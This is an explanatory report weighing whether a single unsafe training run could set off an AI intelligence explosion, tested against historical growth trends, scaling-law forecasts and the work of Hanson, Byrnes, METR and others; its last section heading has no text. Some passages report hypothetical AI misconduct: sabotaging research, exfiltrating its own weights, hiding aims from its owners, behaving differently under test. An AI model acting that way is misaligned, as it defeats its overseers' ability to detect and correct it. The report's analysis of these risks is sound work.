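# Intelligence explosion from an unsafe training run, and the safety argument from historical trends

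## Background: training runs, intelligence explosions and past trends

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own development so much that years of progress happen within months or less. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and for decades mostly philosophers and futurists discussed it. That has changed as AI companies use their models to do more of their own research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group with members at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several universities, argue that governments should prepare for one now.

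In one version of the worry, a company carries out a single training run, the process that produces a new AI model, without adequate safeguards. The model turns out to be good enough at AI research to speed that research up enormously, and events then move too fast for anyone to correct the mistake. A common reply is that technology has always advanced gradually, that AI needs computing power that can't be acquired overnight, and that what looks like one machine's ability really belongs to the society around it.

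### Inside a training run

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets these weights, and nobody writes them by hand. During the run, the model attempts a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples.

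The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, partly through trial and error. The model tries a problem in mathematics or programming, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

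The research group Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 large models and found that training runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects them to stop lengthening at around nine months, because algorithms and chips improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones.

Before a run starts, the developer chooses the data, the design of the model, and how many chips to use for how long. It also decides whether its security and its methods for shaping the model's behaviour are good enough to begin. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that they were not. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its aims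 match what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay.

During a training run, developers can watch the model's error fall, but this error is averaged over a huge variety of material and doesn't show which abilities the model has gained. To find out, they have to test a saved copy, and even then they get only a partial picture. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, that test results don't reliably predict behaviour in real use, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Bad behaviour can also go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after a security breach, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

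AI companies usually use a new model internally before releasing it, and outsiders learn little about this period. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents held steady at about $150 in early summer, then rose to roughly $600 by late August 2026. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they were using it for AI research for weeks before its release.

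### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and capability

Compute is the computing power developers use to train AI, run it, or test research ideas. It requires chips, electricity and time.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much a developer gets out of that compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms alone cut the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 at predicting text, on the same chips, by a factor of 700, or a factor of roughly 2.5 per year.

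Capability, meaning what a model can do, is much harder to quantify. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tracks its growth using a common measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Much of the modelling conflates efficiency with capability. Suppose a new algorithm makes everything ten times more efficient. A company can then run ten times as many copies of the AI researcher it already has, or use the savings to train a better one. These choices may have very different effects. Chan and colleagues point out that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

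### What makes a run unsafe

In this debate, a training run is unsafe if the model may gain dangerous abilities or aims before anyone has measured them or can contain them. The word describes the precautions, so an unsafe run could still produce a harmless model by luck.

Most safety testing happens just before a model's public release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this is too late. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and employees can misuse a model the public doesn't know about. A model with aims its developers did not intend could also try to sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company during internal use, or possibly during training. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release. A company can end the risk from its customers by withdrawing the model, but the weights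 stay on its servers, and stopping the training run does not remove a copy that has already been stolen.

None of this means that large training runs must end in disaster. Amodei objects to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He holds that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. People who fear an intelligence explosion can accept all of that. They worry about a run in which developers neglect these things and the model can do AI research.

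### Good's argument

Good's case for an intelligence explosion has three steps.

1. Imagine an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Its successors could do the same in their turn, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

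Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which fairly describes today's models. He wrote that this machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out that condition.

The weak point is the third step. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but as Cunningham and colleagues observe, it might not. Useful ideas may get harder to find, or the process may run short of something that intelligence cannot supply. For example, the first machine might design a successor that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better, followed by one that is 2.5 percent better, and so on. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good says, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. Whether real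 AI research would level off like this or accelerate depends on how quickly the returns to research effort shrink, which researchers can try to measure.

### Two meanings of "explosion"

Writers use "intelligence explosion" in at least two ways. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour or training compute.

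Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to be real, and takes the infinity as a sign that the equations must stop fitting at some point before that date. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite on every date, so progress could become extraordinarily fast without the mathematical singularity that the stricter definition requires.

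From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues define it. A software-driven intelligence explosion is one that comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The choice of definition matters when reading the sceptics, because a proof that AI capability cannot become infinite by some date would not rule out ten years' progress in ten months.

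### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

People who find reassurance in history usually claim that progress is gradual. This can mean that progress is slow or that it has no sudden jumps, which are separate claims. A discontinuity is an advance far above what extrapolating past progress predicted, and its size is usually expressed in years of progress at the earlier rate.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes an example from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Suppose AI systems design computer chips and need two years of work, as they experience it, to double a chip's speed. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months.

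| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Speed (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| Second | 12 | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 6 | 42 | 8 |
| Fourth | 3 | 45 | 16 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 46.5 | 32 |

Speed can rise smoothly from 1 to 32, yet the last two doublings take four and a half months instead of the four years they would have taken at the original pace.

Taken literally, the series reaches infinity at month 48, which is physically impossible. But if the doubling time stopped shrinking at six weeks, speed would still grow 256-fold every year, and each year would bring as much growth as sixteen years used to. That would be an intelligence explosion by any reasonable reading of "years into months", and it requires neither infinite speed nor a break in the curve.

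Whether an observer would call those last four and a half months a discontinuity depends on the trend they expected and how often they checked. Someone who still expected a doubling every two years would find the result more than three and a half years ahead of schedule. Someone who had updated to the latest doubling time of six months would find it seven and a half months ahead, and someone who had spotted the halving pattern would not be surprised at all. AI models are released one at a time, so if one came out at month 42 and the next at month 46.5, the public would see a fourfold leap between them, even if progress inside the company had been smooth. Ord lists this among the dangers of AI that improves AI, because larger jumps between releases deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

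There could also be a discontinuity without an explosion. For example, one idea might quadruple capability overnight and then lead to no further gains for a decade.

Good's argument describes what happens once a machine outclasses its designers, but not how suddenly such a machine appears, so it does not settle whether there will be a jump. The dispute is about more than speed. METR researchers noted in July 2026 that capabilities had already grown rapidly for five years, and they want to know whether to expect an acceleration.

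### The argument from past trends

The argument from past trends is that a future AI system is unlikely to cause a sudden catastrophe, because past technological progress was gradual and people survived it. The economist Robin Hanson has long defended a well-known version. It rests on three assumptions. The first is that AI progress will stay gradual, so weaker systems will give warning of stronger ones. The second is that compute limits the pace, because any AI, however clever, needs chips to test its ideas, and chip factories take years to build. The third is that capability grows across a whole society of firms, tools and people, or of many AIs, so no single system can pull far ahead of the rest.

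The table above is a reason for caution about the first assumption. Warnings are useful only if there is time to act on them, and a smooth curve can still be too steep to allow that. The second assumption matters most if the first fails, because a real shortage of compute could hold back an explosion even if many past trends turned out to have broken.

This report first sets out in full how one training run could lead to an intelligence explosion, and then the safety argument from historical trends as its defenders put it. It then tests the argument's three claims, starting with the claim that progress is gradual, which it checks against the record of past technologies, the statistics of rare disasters and the mathematics of research that speeds itself up. The limits of compute come next, followed by the claim about society.

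## How one training run could start an intelligence explosion

The claim that a single training run could start an intelligence explosion rests on five premises:

1. A developer begins a run without knowing which abilities the finished model will have.
2. The run produces a model that can speed up AI research enormously.
3. The developer puts the model to work on AI research, or the model does such research without permission.
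4. Each improvement helps to bring about the next, for long enough to compress years of progress into months.
5. Nobody notices and stops the process in time.

Two of these describe how AI companies already work. Developers can forecast some test scores but not everything a model will be able to do. They also use new models for internal research before release, perhaps for weeks if Willison has read OpenAI's spending correctly. Models do a growing share of AI research, but no company has publicly shown one that can build a much better successor without people directing the work. Nobody has settled whether such improvements would then keep leading to further ones.

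A training run could produce the crucial model in three ways. The model could be the next large language model (a model that learns mainly from text), now good enough to do the research itself. It could use a new and far more efficient kind of algorithm. Or it could gain a decisive ability in the middle of the run, between two tests.

### A model that can do AI research

Suppose a company trains its next language model and finds that it can do AI research as well as a good human researcher. The company can run thousands of copies on chips it already owns. The copies propose changes to the training algorithm, write the code, test the changes on small models and use the best ones in the next training run. That run produces a better researcher, and the company repeats the process. Most of the progress comes from these later runs rather than from the unsafe run that started the explosion.

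If every model is only slightly better at research than the one before, it is hard to say which run started an intelligence explosion, and people have time to learn from each model. A single run matters much more if research speeds up abruptly near full automation. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes ten times as fast as before. At 99%, it goes a hundred times as fast, and once no human steps remain, only the experiments take time. A modest gain in ability could therefore speed up research greatly if it removed the last human steps.

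### A new kind of algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, doubts that language models will ever get that far. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning method that can work out any subject on its own, and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering. He expects somebody to find the method eventually, probably within 5 to 25 years, with sudden results.

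Byrnes cites the human brain as proof that such a method exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Its design has to fit into the small human genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet it enabled humans to invent farming, science and space rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. A person can take up industrial design without a new kind of brain, and by the same reasoning, an AI with the right learning method wouldn't need a research project for every new skill.

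Byrnes then argues that a brain-like AI would go quickly from its first impressive result to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. A language model becomes useful quickly because it imitates human text, but then has trouble surpassing that text. A brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. For most of its development it would look useless next to a language model, but whatever brought it to human level would take it further. Byrnes guesses that the step from impressive result to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two years of calendar time. He doesn't rule out that a single training run, perhaps a couple of weeks long, would reach both.

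Whoever found the method would have a sudden and enormous lead. Byrnes expects the system to need very little compute, so this could be a small group with a few chips and no investors to satisfy. The group would have no reason to sell an early version, since its engineers could spend that time making the system much better. The rest of the world might not hear of the method until a superintelligence already existed.

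This differs from automated research in a way that a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom brings out:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

In the automated version, AI gets harder to improve, but the effort to improve it grows even faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty to fall sharply once someone knows the right method, so progress would be sudden even if the effort stayed the same. His scenario doesn't need AI to do AI research, but it would become an intelligence explosion in the strict sense only when the new system took over the research. Byrnes thinks that could shorten an already short period.

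The brain is good evidence that an efficient learning method is possible, but much weaker evidence about how quickly engineers would get from a first version to a finished one. Several of the critics who responded to the post focused on that speed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects developers to find a poor version of the method first. They would run it on a very large cluster of chips, perhaps combined with a language model, and it would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

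Greenblatt also argues that the AlphaZero comparison counts against Byrnes. He estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised AlphaZero's skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. At that rate, going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman 7.5 would have taken 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI that is level with top human experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times the compute. This is a serious obstacle for a group in a basement, but less of one for a large company if Byrnes is right that human-level AI needs about one gaming chip, because leading developers already have vastly more computing power than that.

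Another commenter pointed out that evolution works in small steps that must each be useful by themselves. The brain's method may therefore be twenty separate inventions, and engineers who found them one by one would get a slightly better AI each time. Byrnes answers that a system with half of them might do nothing that language models can't already do, so the work would attract no attention until the set was almost complete.

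A more basic doubt is that there may be no secret left to find. Several other designs match the performance of the transformer, the standard design for language models, without clearly beating it. One critic takes this as a sign that gains come mostly from scale, and that language models may already do much of what the cortex does. Byrnes can reply that all these designs learn in broadly the same way, so any limit they share may come from that way of learning.

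Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to the extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. But he gave roughly a 10% chance to a sudden algorithmic jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, happening before AI can fully automate AI research. A jump of that size would be enough to upset plans that assume gradual progress.

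Byrnes's low opinion of language models has held up less well than the rest of his argument. He expected them to remain research aids, comparable to search engines and programming tools, but AI companies now leave a growing share of their own research to them. If a language model found the missing learning method, automated research would lead directly to Byrnes's scenario. Byrnes had considered this possibility and wasn't sure it mattered, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

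### A sharp rise within one run

A familiar kind of model could also surprise its developer by gaining an important ability between tests. The likelihood of this depends on what developers can predict.

They can predict the training loss, the model's average error on its training task, very well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

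L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from small training runs. If α is 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of weights by ten halves the middle term. As N and D grow, the loss falls smoothly towards e, but never below it.

Particular abilities are harder to forecast. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness could come from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, so it solves the whole problem with probability p^10. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of solved problems goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A researcher who counts only finished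 solutions would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even though the model's accuracy on each step improved steadily.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that using a different score makes some of the jumps disappear but not others. For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one anyway, because if a model has to get ten steps right to steal its own weights, it still fails when it gets only nine right. Schaeffer's point is still useful to testers, because progress on the single steps can warn them that a model is getting close to completing the whole task.

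Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). The other 28 fell into five irregular patterns, only one of which was a sudden breakthrough. On some tasks larger models did worse, and on others the scores went up and down or showed no trend. The pattern also changed with the set-up. One test of common sense looked erratic in one study but gave a clean curve in another. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that post-training can shift a model's performance substantially with no change in its pre-training compute. A forecast based only on the size of the pre-training run will miss this.

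Forecasts have since improved. If every small model scores zero on a hard test, there is no trend to extend. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, solved this problem by showing the models part of a worked solution. They found that more help and more scale raised scores in much the same way, so they could fit one formula to both and use it to predict how a large model would score with no help. From models trained with at most 10^20 arithmetic operations, they forecast how a model with 1,000 times as much training compute would do on a test of school mathematics. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard forecast was 13 points too low. Across several tests and families of models, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

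This weakens the premise that developers start a run without knowing what it will produce, at least for abilities that someone has thought to test. But the method needs either a correct solution to reveal or a stronger model to supply hints. Nobody has a worked solution for designing a much better AI, and no stronger model exists to supply hints about an ability that no model has yet.

Forecasts of this kind also concern finished models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed abilities appearing one at a time during training. They trained small language models of five sizes, with ten runs per size that differed only in their random starting values, and tested copies saved at up to 154 points in a run. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed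 very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump varied randomly between runs, though larger models jumped earlier on average and some of the smallest never did.

For most of the run, consecutive copies were 1,000 steps apart, about 0.7% of the total. In a three-month run, 0.7% would be about 15 hours. Nobody knows whether a large model would pick up a skill as complex as AI research in this way, and the largest model in the experiment had only 410 million weights.

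Training by trial and error can produce even more dramatic leaps. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a language model on programming puzzles based on a game about sorting robots. Before this training, the model failed every puzzle, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers first rewarded partly correct programs to get learning started, then switched to rewarding only fully correct ones. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct. Then the rate shot up and ended near 100%. Anyone testing the model at step 400 would have concluded that it couldn't do the puzzles. The leap was narrow, however, as models trained this way still did badly on problems that called for a different kind of solution.

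*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports something similar in large-scale pre-training, except that different abilities appear suddenly at different times. This is somewhat reassuring, because AI research takes many skills, and if they arrive one after another, a model's overall research ability can rise fairly smoothly even though each skill appears abruptly. A sharp overall rise would require the model to gain a skill whose absence had been holding back all the others. Such skills may exist. For instance, a model that knows a great deal but can't notice its own mistakes might improve at nearly everything once it learned to notice them.

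*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that tests of a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. It also notes that the mechanism behind an ability sometimes develops gradually before the ability shows in the model's behaviour. Researchers who could recognise such a mechanism early would get a warning that ordinary tests don't give.

### Luck and the uranium at Oak Ridge

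Liron Shapira, a writer on AI risk, argued that AI's past gains in ability, which came without a catastrophe, do not show that the next ones will be harmless. He made this argument in the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), his reply to Robin Hanson. In his view, each gain was a step of unknown size, and people were lucky that none of the new abilities let AI rapidly improve itself. For example, learning to chat about any topic did not enable models to build better models. Shapira saw no reason to be more than 90% confident that future gains would come at a survivable pace.

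Shapira compared this with an incident from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. In his account, the physicist Richard Feynman prevented an accident by pointing out that laboratories were storing too much uranium too close together. He argued that people were lucky that someone caught the mistake, and also that a nuclear chain reaction would not have spread to the atmosphere.

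The story is broadly true. Feynman's account, *Los Alamos From Below*, places it at Oak Ridge, a production plant in Tennessee where workers were learning to separate uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium. Another physicist, Emilio Segrè, saw the danger first. He had gone there to find out why the plant kept getting its measurements wrong, and noticed workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes.

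The Army knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms and that the plant would never hold that much, but it did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective. With water present, less than a hundredth of that amount could start a reaction and kill the people nearby. Feynman inspected the whole plant and found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported, because boxes stacked in one room stood right behind the wall of another.

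In *Feynman's War*, the historian Peter Galison (1998) confirms the visit and dates Feynman's meeting with the plant's managers to 25 April 1944. He also gives the limits from Feynman's report. The plant could safely store any quantity of natural uranium, but it could keep only 350 grams of 50% enriched uranium in water unless it added cadmium, which absorbs neutrons.

Oak Ridge had produced only tiny amounts of uranium-235 by then, and the physicists corrected the plans before hazardous quantities existed. This makes the story more encouraging than Shapira's version, although it was still luck that Segrè walked past the right tank. The physicists also had a theory from which they could calculate a safe limit in grams, whereas AI developers have no theory that tells them how much training is safe or which ability would let a model improve itself.

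Hanson objected that Shapira appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other way of estimating the risk. This is a fair criticism of the word "luck", because we were lucky with earlier models only if one of them might have started an intelligence explosion. We can't tell how close those models were to being able to improve themselves just from the fact that they couldn't. But we also can't conclude from it that the next model will be safe.

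### Whether the owners would notice

In the same exchange, Hanson accused his critics of assuming what they had to prove. A superintelligent AI might well be able to hide its plans from the people who run it, but it has to become superintelligent first, and during its early growth it is still an ordinary product whose owners watch it closely. He argued that companies test their software thoroughly, track their revenue in detail and would soon notice if something were going wrong.

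One commenter replied that developers have little idea what their models can do before training, during it, or even for a while afterwards. Others doubted that ordinary software gets such careful testing. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that much of the internet relied on, went undetected for about two years. Developers wouldn't see a warning in their revenue either, because a model with hidden aims would have no reason to annoy customers before it was ready to act.

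Developers have become much better at forecasting test scores, so the claim that they have little idea what to expect is too strong today. But they still miss important things. OpenAI, for example, did not notice a shared message board for months.

Hanson's argument also requires the owners to stop the growth once they notice it. If a model is speeding up AI research, the first sign of danger is that the company's research is going unusually well, which is what the company wanted. Managers would have to recognise that success as an emergency, possibly with a competitor close behind. Anthropic delayed a run without an incident to prompt it, which shows that a company can hold back, though the delay was only six weeks.

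Hanson's argument works best against an acceleration that takes many months and many training runs, because a large company could hardly overlook it. It works less well against an ability that appears late in a run, when the developer may not test again until training ends. Byrnes's scenario is the hardest case for Hanson's argument because a brain-like system would keep learning after training. It might fail a test and work out the answer a few days later, so testers would have to judge what it could learn to do, and they have little experience of that.

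Hanson objects that such scenarios combine several unlikely assumptions whose only support is that they are logically possible. He thinks the historical record of how fast technologies and economies have changed is better evidence.

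## Stating the argument from past trends

"Technology has always advanced gradually" is an observation about the past. Using it as reassurance about a future training run takes four steps, and each step needs an assumption.

1. Choose a reference class, meaning the set of past cases to compare with the new one. It might be major technologies, economic eras or earlier AI models. This assumes that the next AI system resembles them in the ways that matter.
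2. Choose a measure, such as economic output, test scores or deaths. This assumes that the measure would register the danger.
3. Extrapolate from the past values to the next one. This assumes that the process behind those values will continue unchanged.
4. Infer a limit on how fast or harmful the next step can be. This assumes that knowing what usually happens tells you how bad an unusual case could get.

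The third assumption matters most. If a savings account has paid 3% for twenty years, it will probably pay 3% next year, provided the bank keeps the same policy. The old statements are evidence about that policy, so they are much less useful for predicting the rate once the bank announces a new one. So far, people have directed AI research, with growing help from machines. If machines take over completely, the process behind the trend changes at the point the forecast is meant to cover. The trend might still hold, perhaps because chip supply was setting the pace all along, but somebody would have to show that separately.

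### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson (1998) spells out these steps more fully than most in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. His reference class is the major eras of economic history, and his measure is world output, which he traced back two million years, partly from population estimates. He found that three eras of steady exponential growth fit the data well.

| Era | Time for output to double | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the era before |
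|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145-fold |

The first speed-up is for foraging relative to the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size had doubled roughly every 34 million years. The industrial doubling time is shorter than the roughly 15 years that output took to double when Hanson was writing, because his model treats the change from farming to industry as slow and still under way.

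To extrapolate, Hanson assumed that the size of each speed-up is a random draw from a distribution that never changes. He stated this third assumption more openly than is usual. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

So the best-known argument from past trends predicts an upheaval. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such an era, but he still holds the general view. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he expects the world economy to start doubling every few months or faster sometime in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, and says another speed-up could follow a year or two later.

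He is reassured because he expects the transition to take roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal that an AI has the wrong aims.

The decade has a looser basis than the doubling times. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson observed that farming took a few millennia to take over and industry a few centuries. Both transitions took much less time than output had previously taken to double. Output now doubles every 15 years, so the next transition should take less than 15 years, but that is only an upper limit. If farming took 3,000 years to take over and industry took 300, the first transition lasted little more than 1% of a forager doubling time and the second a third of a farming doubling time. Applying those fractions to 15 years gives a next transition of two to three months in the first case and five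 years in the second.

Hanson's other estimates are also shorter than a decade. In *Testing My Growth Model* he predicted a change within five years. In the 2008 article he calculated that, if the next transition resembled the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal, and might then grow a million-fold in two more years. A transition like the one to farming would be "even more sudden". So a decade is near the slow end of what his method supports.

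Hanson also tested his method by fitting it to data that stopped in 1900. One version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version, which produced the table, predicted only 22-fold growth because it dated the industrial transition forty years too late. He concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates. But the industrial era had already begun by 1900, so neither test shows whether the method can predict a new era.

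The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. The version that did better in the 1900 test treats output as a sum of four exponentials. It fits the full record almost as well as the version in the table, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and its estimates for the next doubling time range from about 18 days to four years. A historical analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes an economy that has tended to double faster as it got bigger, without separate eras. Hanson had tried a simple curve of that kind, but it fitted worse and reached infinity in 2004.

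AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should use the long acceleration in growth or the slowdown of recent decades. A researcher who had built one of these models admitted, in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no more enlightening than a verbal debate.

Hanson gives a reason to expect smooth growth, at least within an era. A complex product has thousands of parts, so even a very large improvement in one part improves the whole only a little. Systems made of many such products should improve even more smoothly, and the world economy most smoothly of all.

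This is plausible, but it is a reason not to apply the result to a single AI model, which is far smaller than the world economy. A company that produced one part in 100,000 of world output could grow a thousandfold and raise the total by only 1%. Hanson would answer that competitors would not let one company get so far ahead, but that is a claim about how firms compete, and his table contains no evidence for it.

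### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, computers and the internet. They expect AI's effects to be as large, but spread over decades. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through society.

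Electrification barely raised measured productivity until nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays in AI. AlphaZero mastered chess after only hours of practice, but self-driving cars took over two decades because they had to practise safely on real roads.

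This argument is more careful than "progress is gradual". Narayanan and Kapoor name the causes of the delay, so others can check whether those causes apply to AI. They also avoid the fourth assumption, because they present slow change as the median outcome rather than a limit. They accept that AI methods might improve suddenly, but argue that society would still change slowly because, in their view, both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its use.

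An unsafe training run is a hard case for this view because a company can use a new model for its own research without convincing hospitals, rebuilding factories or waiting for customers to change their habits. Some of the dangers METR described, such as stolen weights and sabotaged research, can arise in the laboratory before any product exists, and so before most of the kinds of delay that slowed the adoption of electricity would apply.

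In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) later defended the framework as holding "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through AI that improves itself. In a note that September, he drew on a precedent much closer to AI research. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they deliver only moderately faster and still need engineers.

He expects much the same when AI takes over the individual tasks of AI research, because people would still do the work that falls between those tasks and that nobody can fully specify. He calls the precedent "no guarantee" but the right default. He makes an exception for a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people, because he thinks human control could break down there. A training run that produced a model able to do this would fall under his exception.

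### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, uses the history of AI as the reference class. He argues that sixty years without the explosion Good predicted in 1965 should make people more sceptical. He reports that attempts at self-improvement level off after a cycle or two and that people, not models, came up with every major recent advance. He also finds that training loss fell smoothly and its fall never sped up.

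He writes that progress has meanwhile become more expensive. Annual research spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

Two of these findings can't support his conclusion. No model can score above 100% on MMLU, so the gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. And El Louadi calculated the loss curve instead of measuring it. He put the growth of computing power into a formula that assumes a smooth relationship between compute and loss, so the curve would have had no bend even if AI had been improving itself.

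The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are also weaker evidence than they sound. Good predicted an explosion once a machine could design machines better than people can. For most of that time, no machine could do useful AI research, so Good's followers and his critics both expected no explosion, and the absence of one in those years doesn't count against his theory.

The last few years are a better test, and progress in them has been less steady than El Louadi reported. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures show progress speeding up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The speed-up contradicts the claim of an unbroken trend, but it doesn't show that AI was improving itself, because people came up with the idea for reasoning models.

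More direct evidence came in November 2026, when *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence, so outsiders can't fully check it. Two years of progress in one is far from an explosion, but the claim that nobody has observed AI speeding up its own development is no longer accurate.

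Sceptics can use the new data too. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates from current measurements that this effect would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. His argument is better than counting the years since 1965 because he tries to measure the process that would produce an explosion.

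### Shapira's bomb

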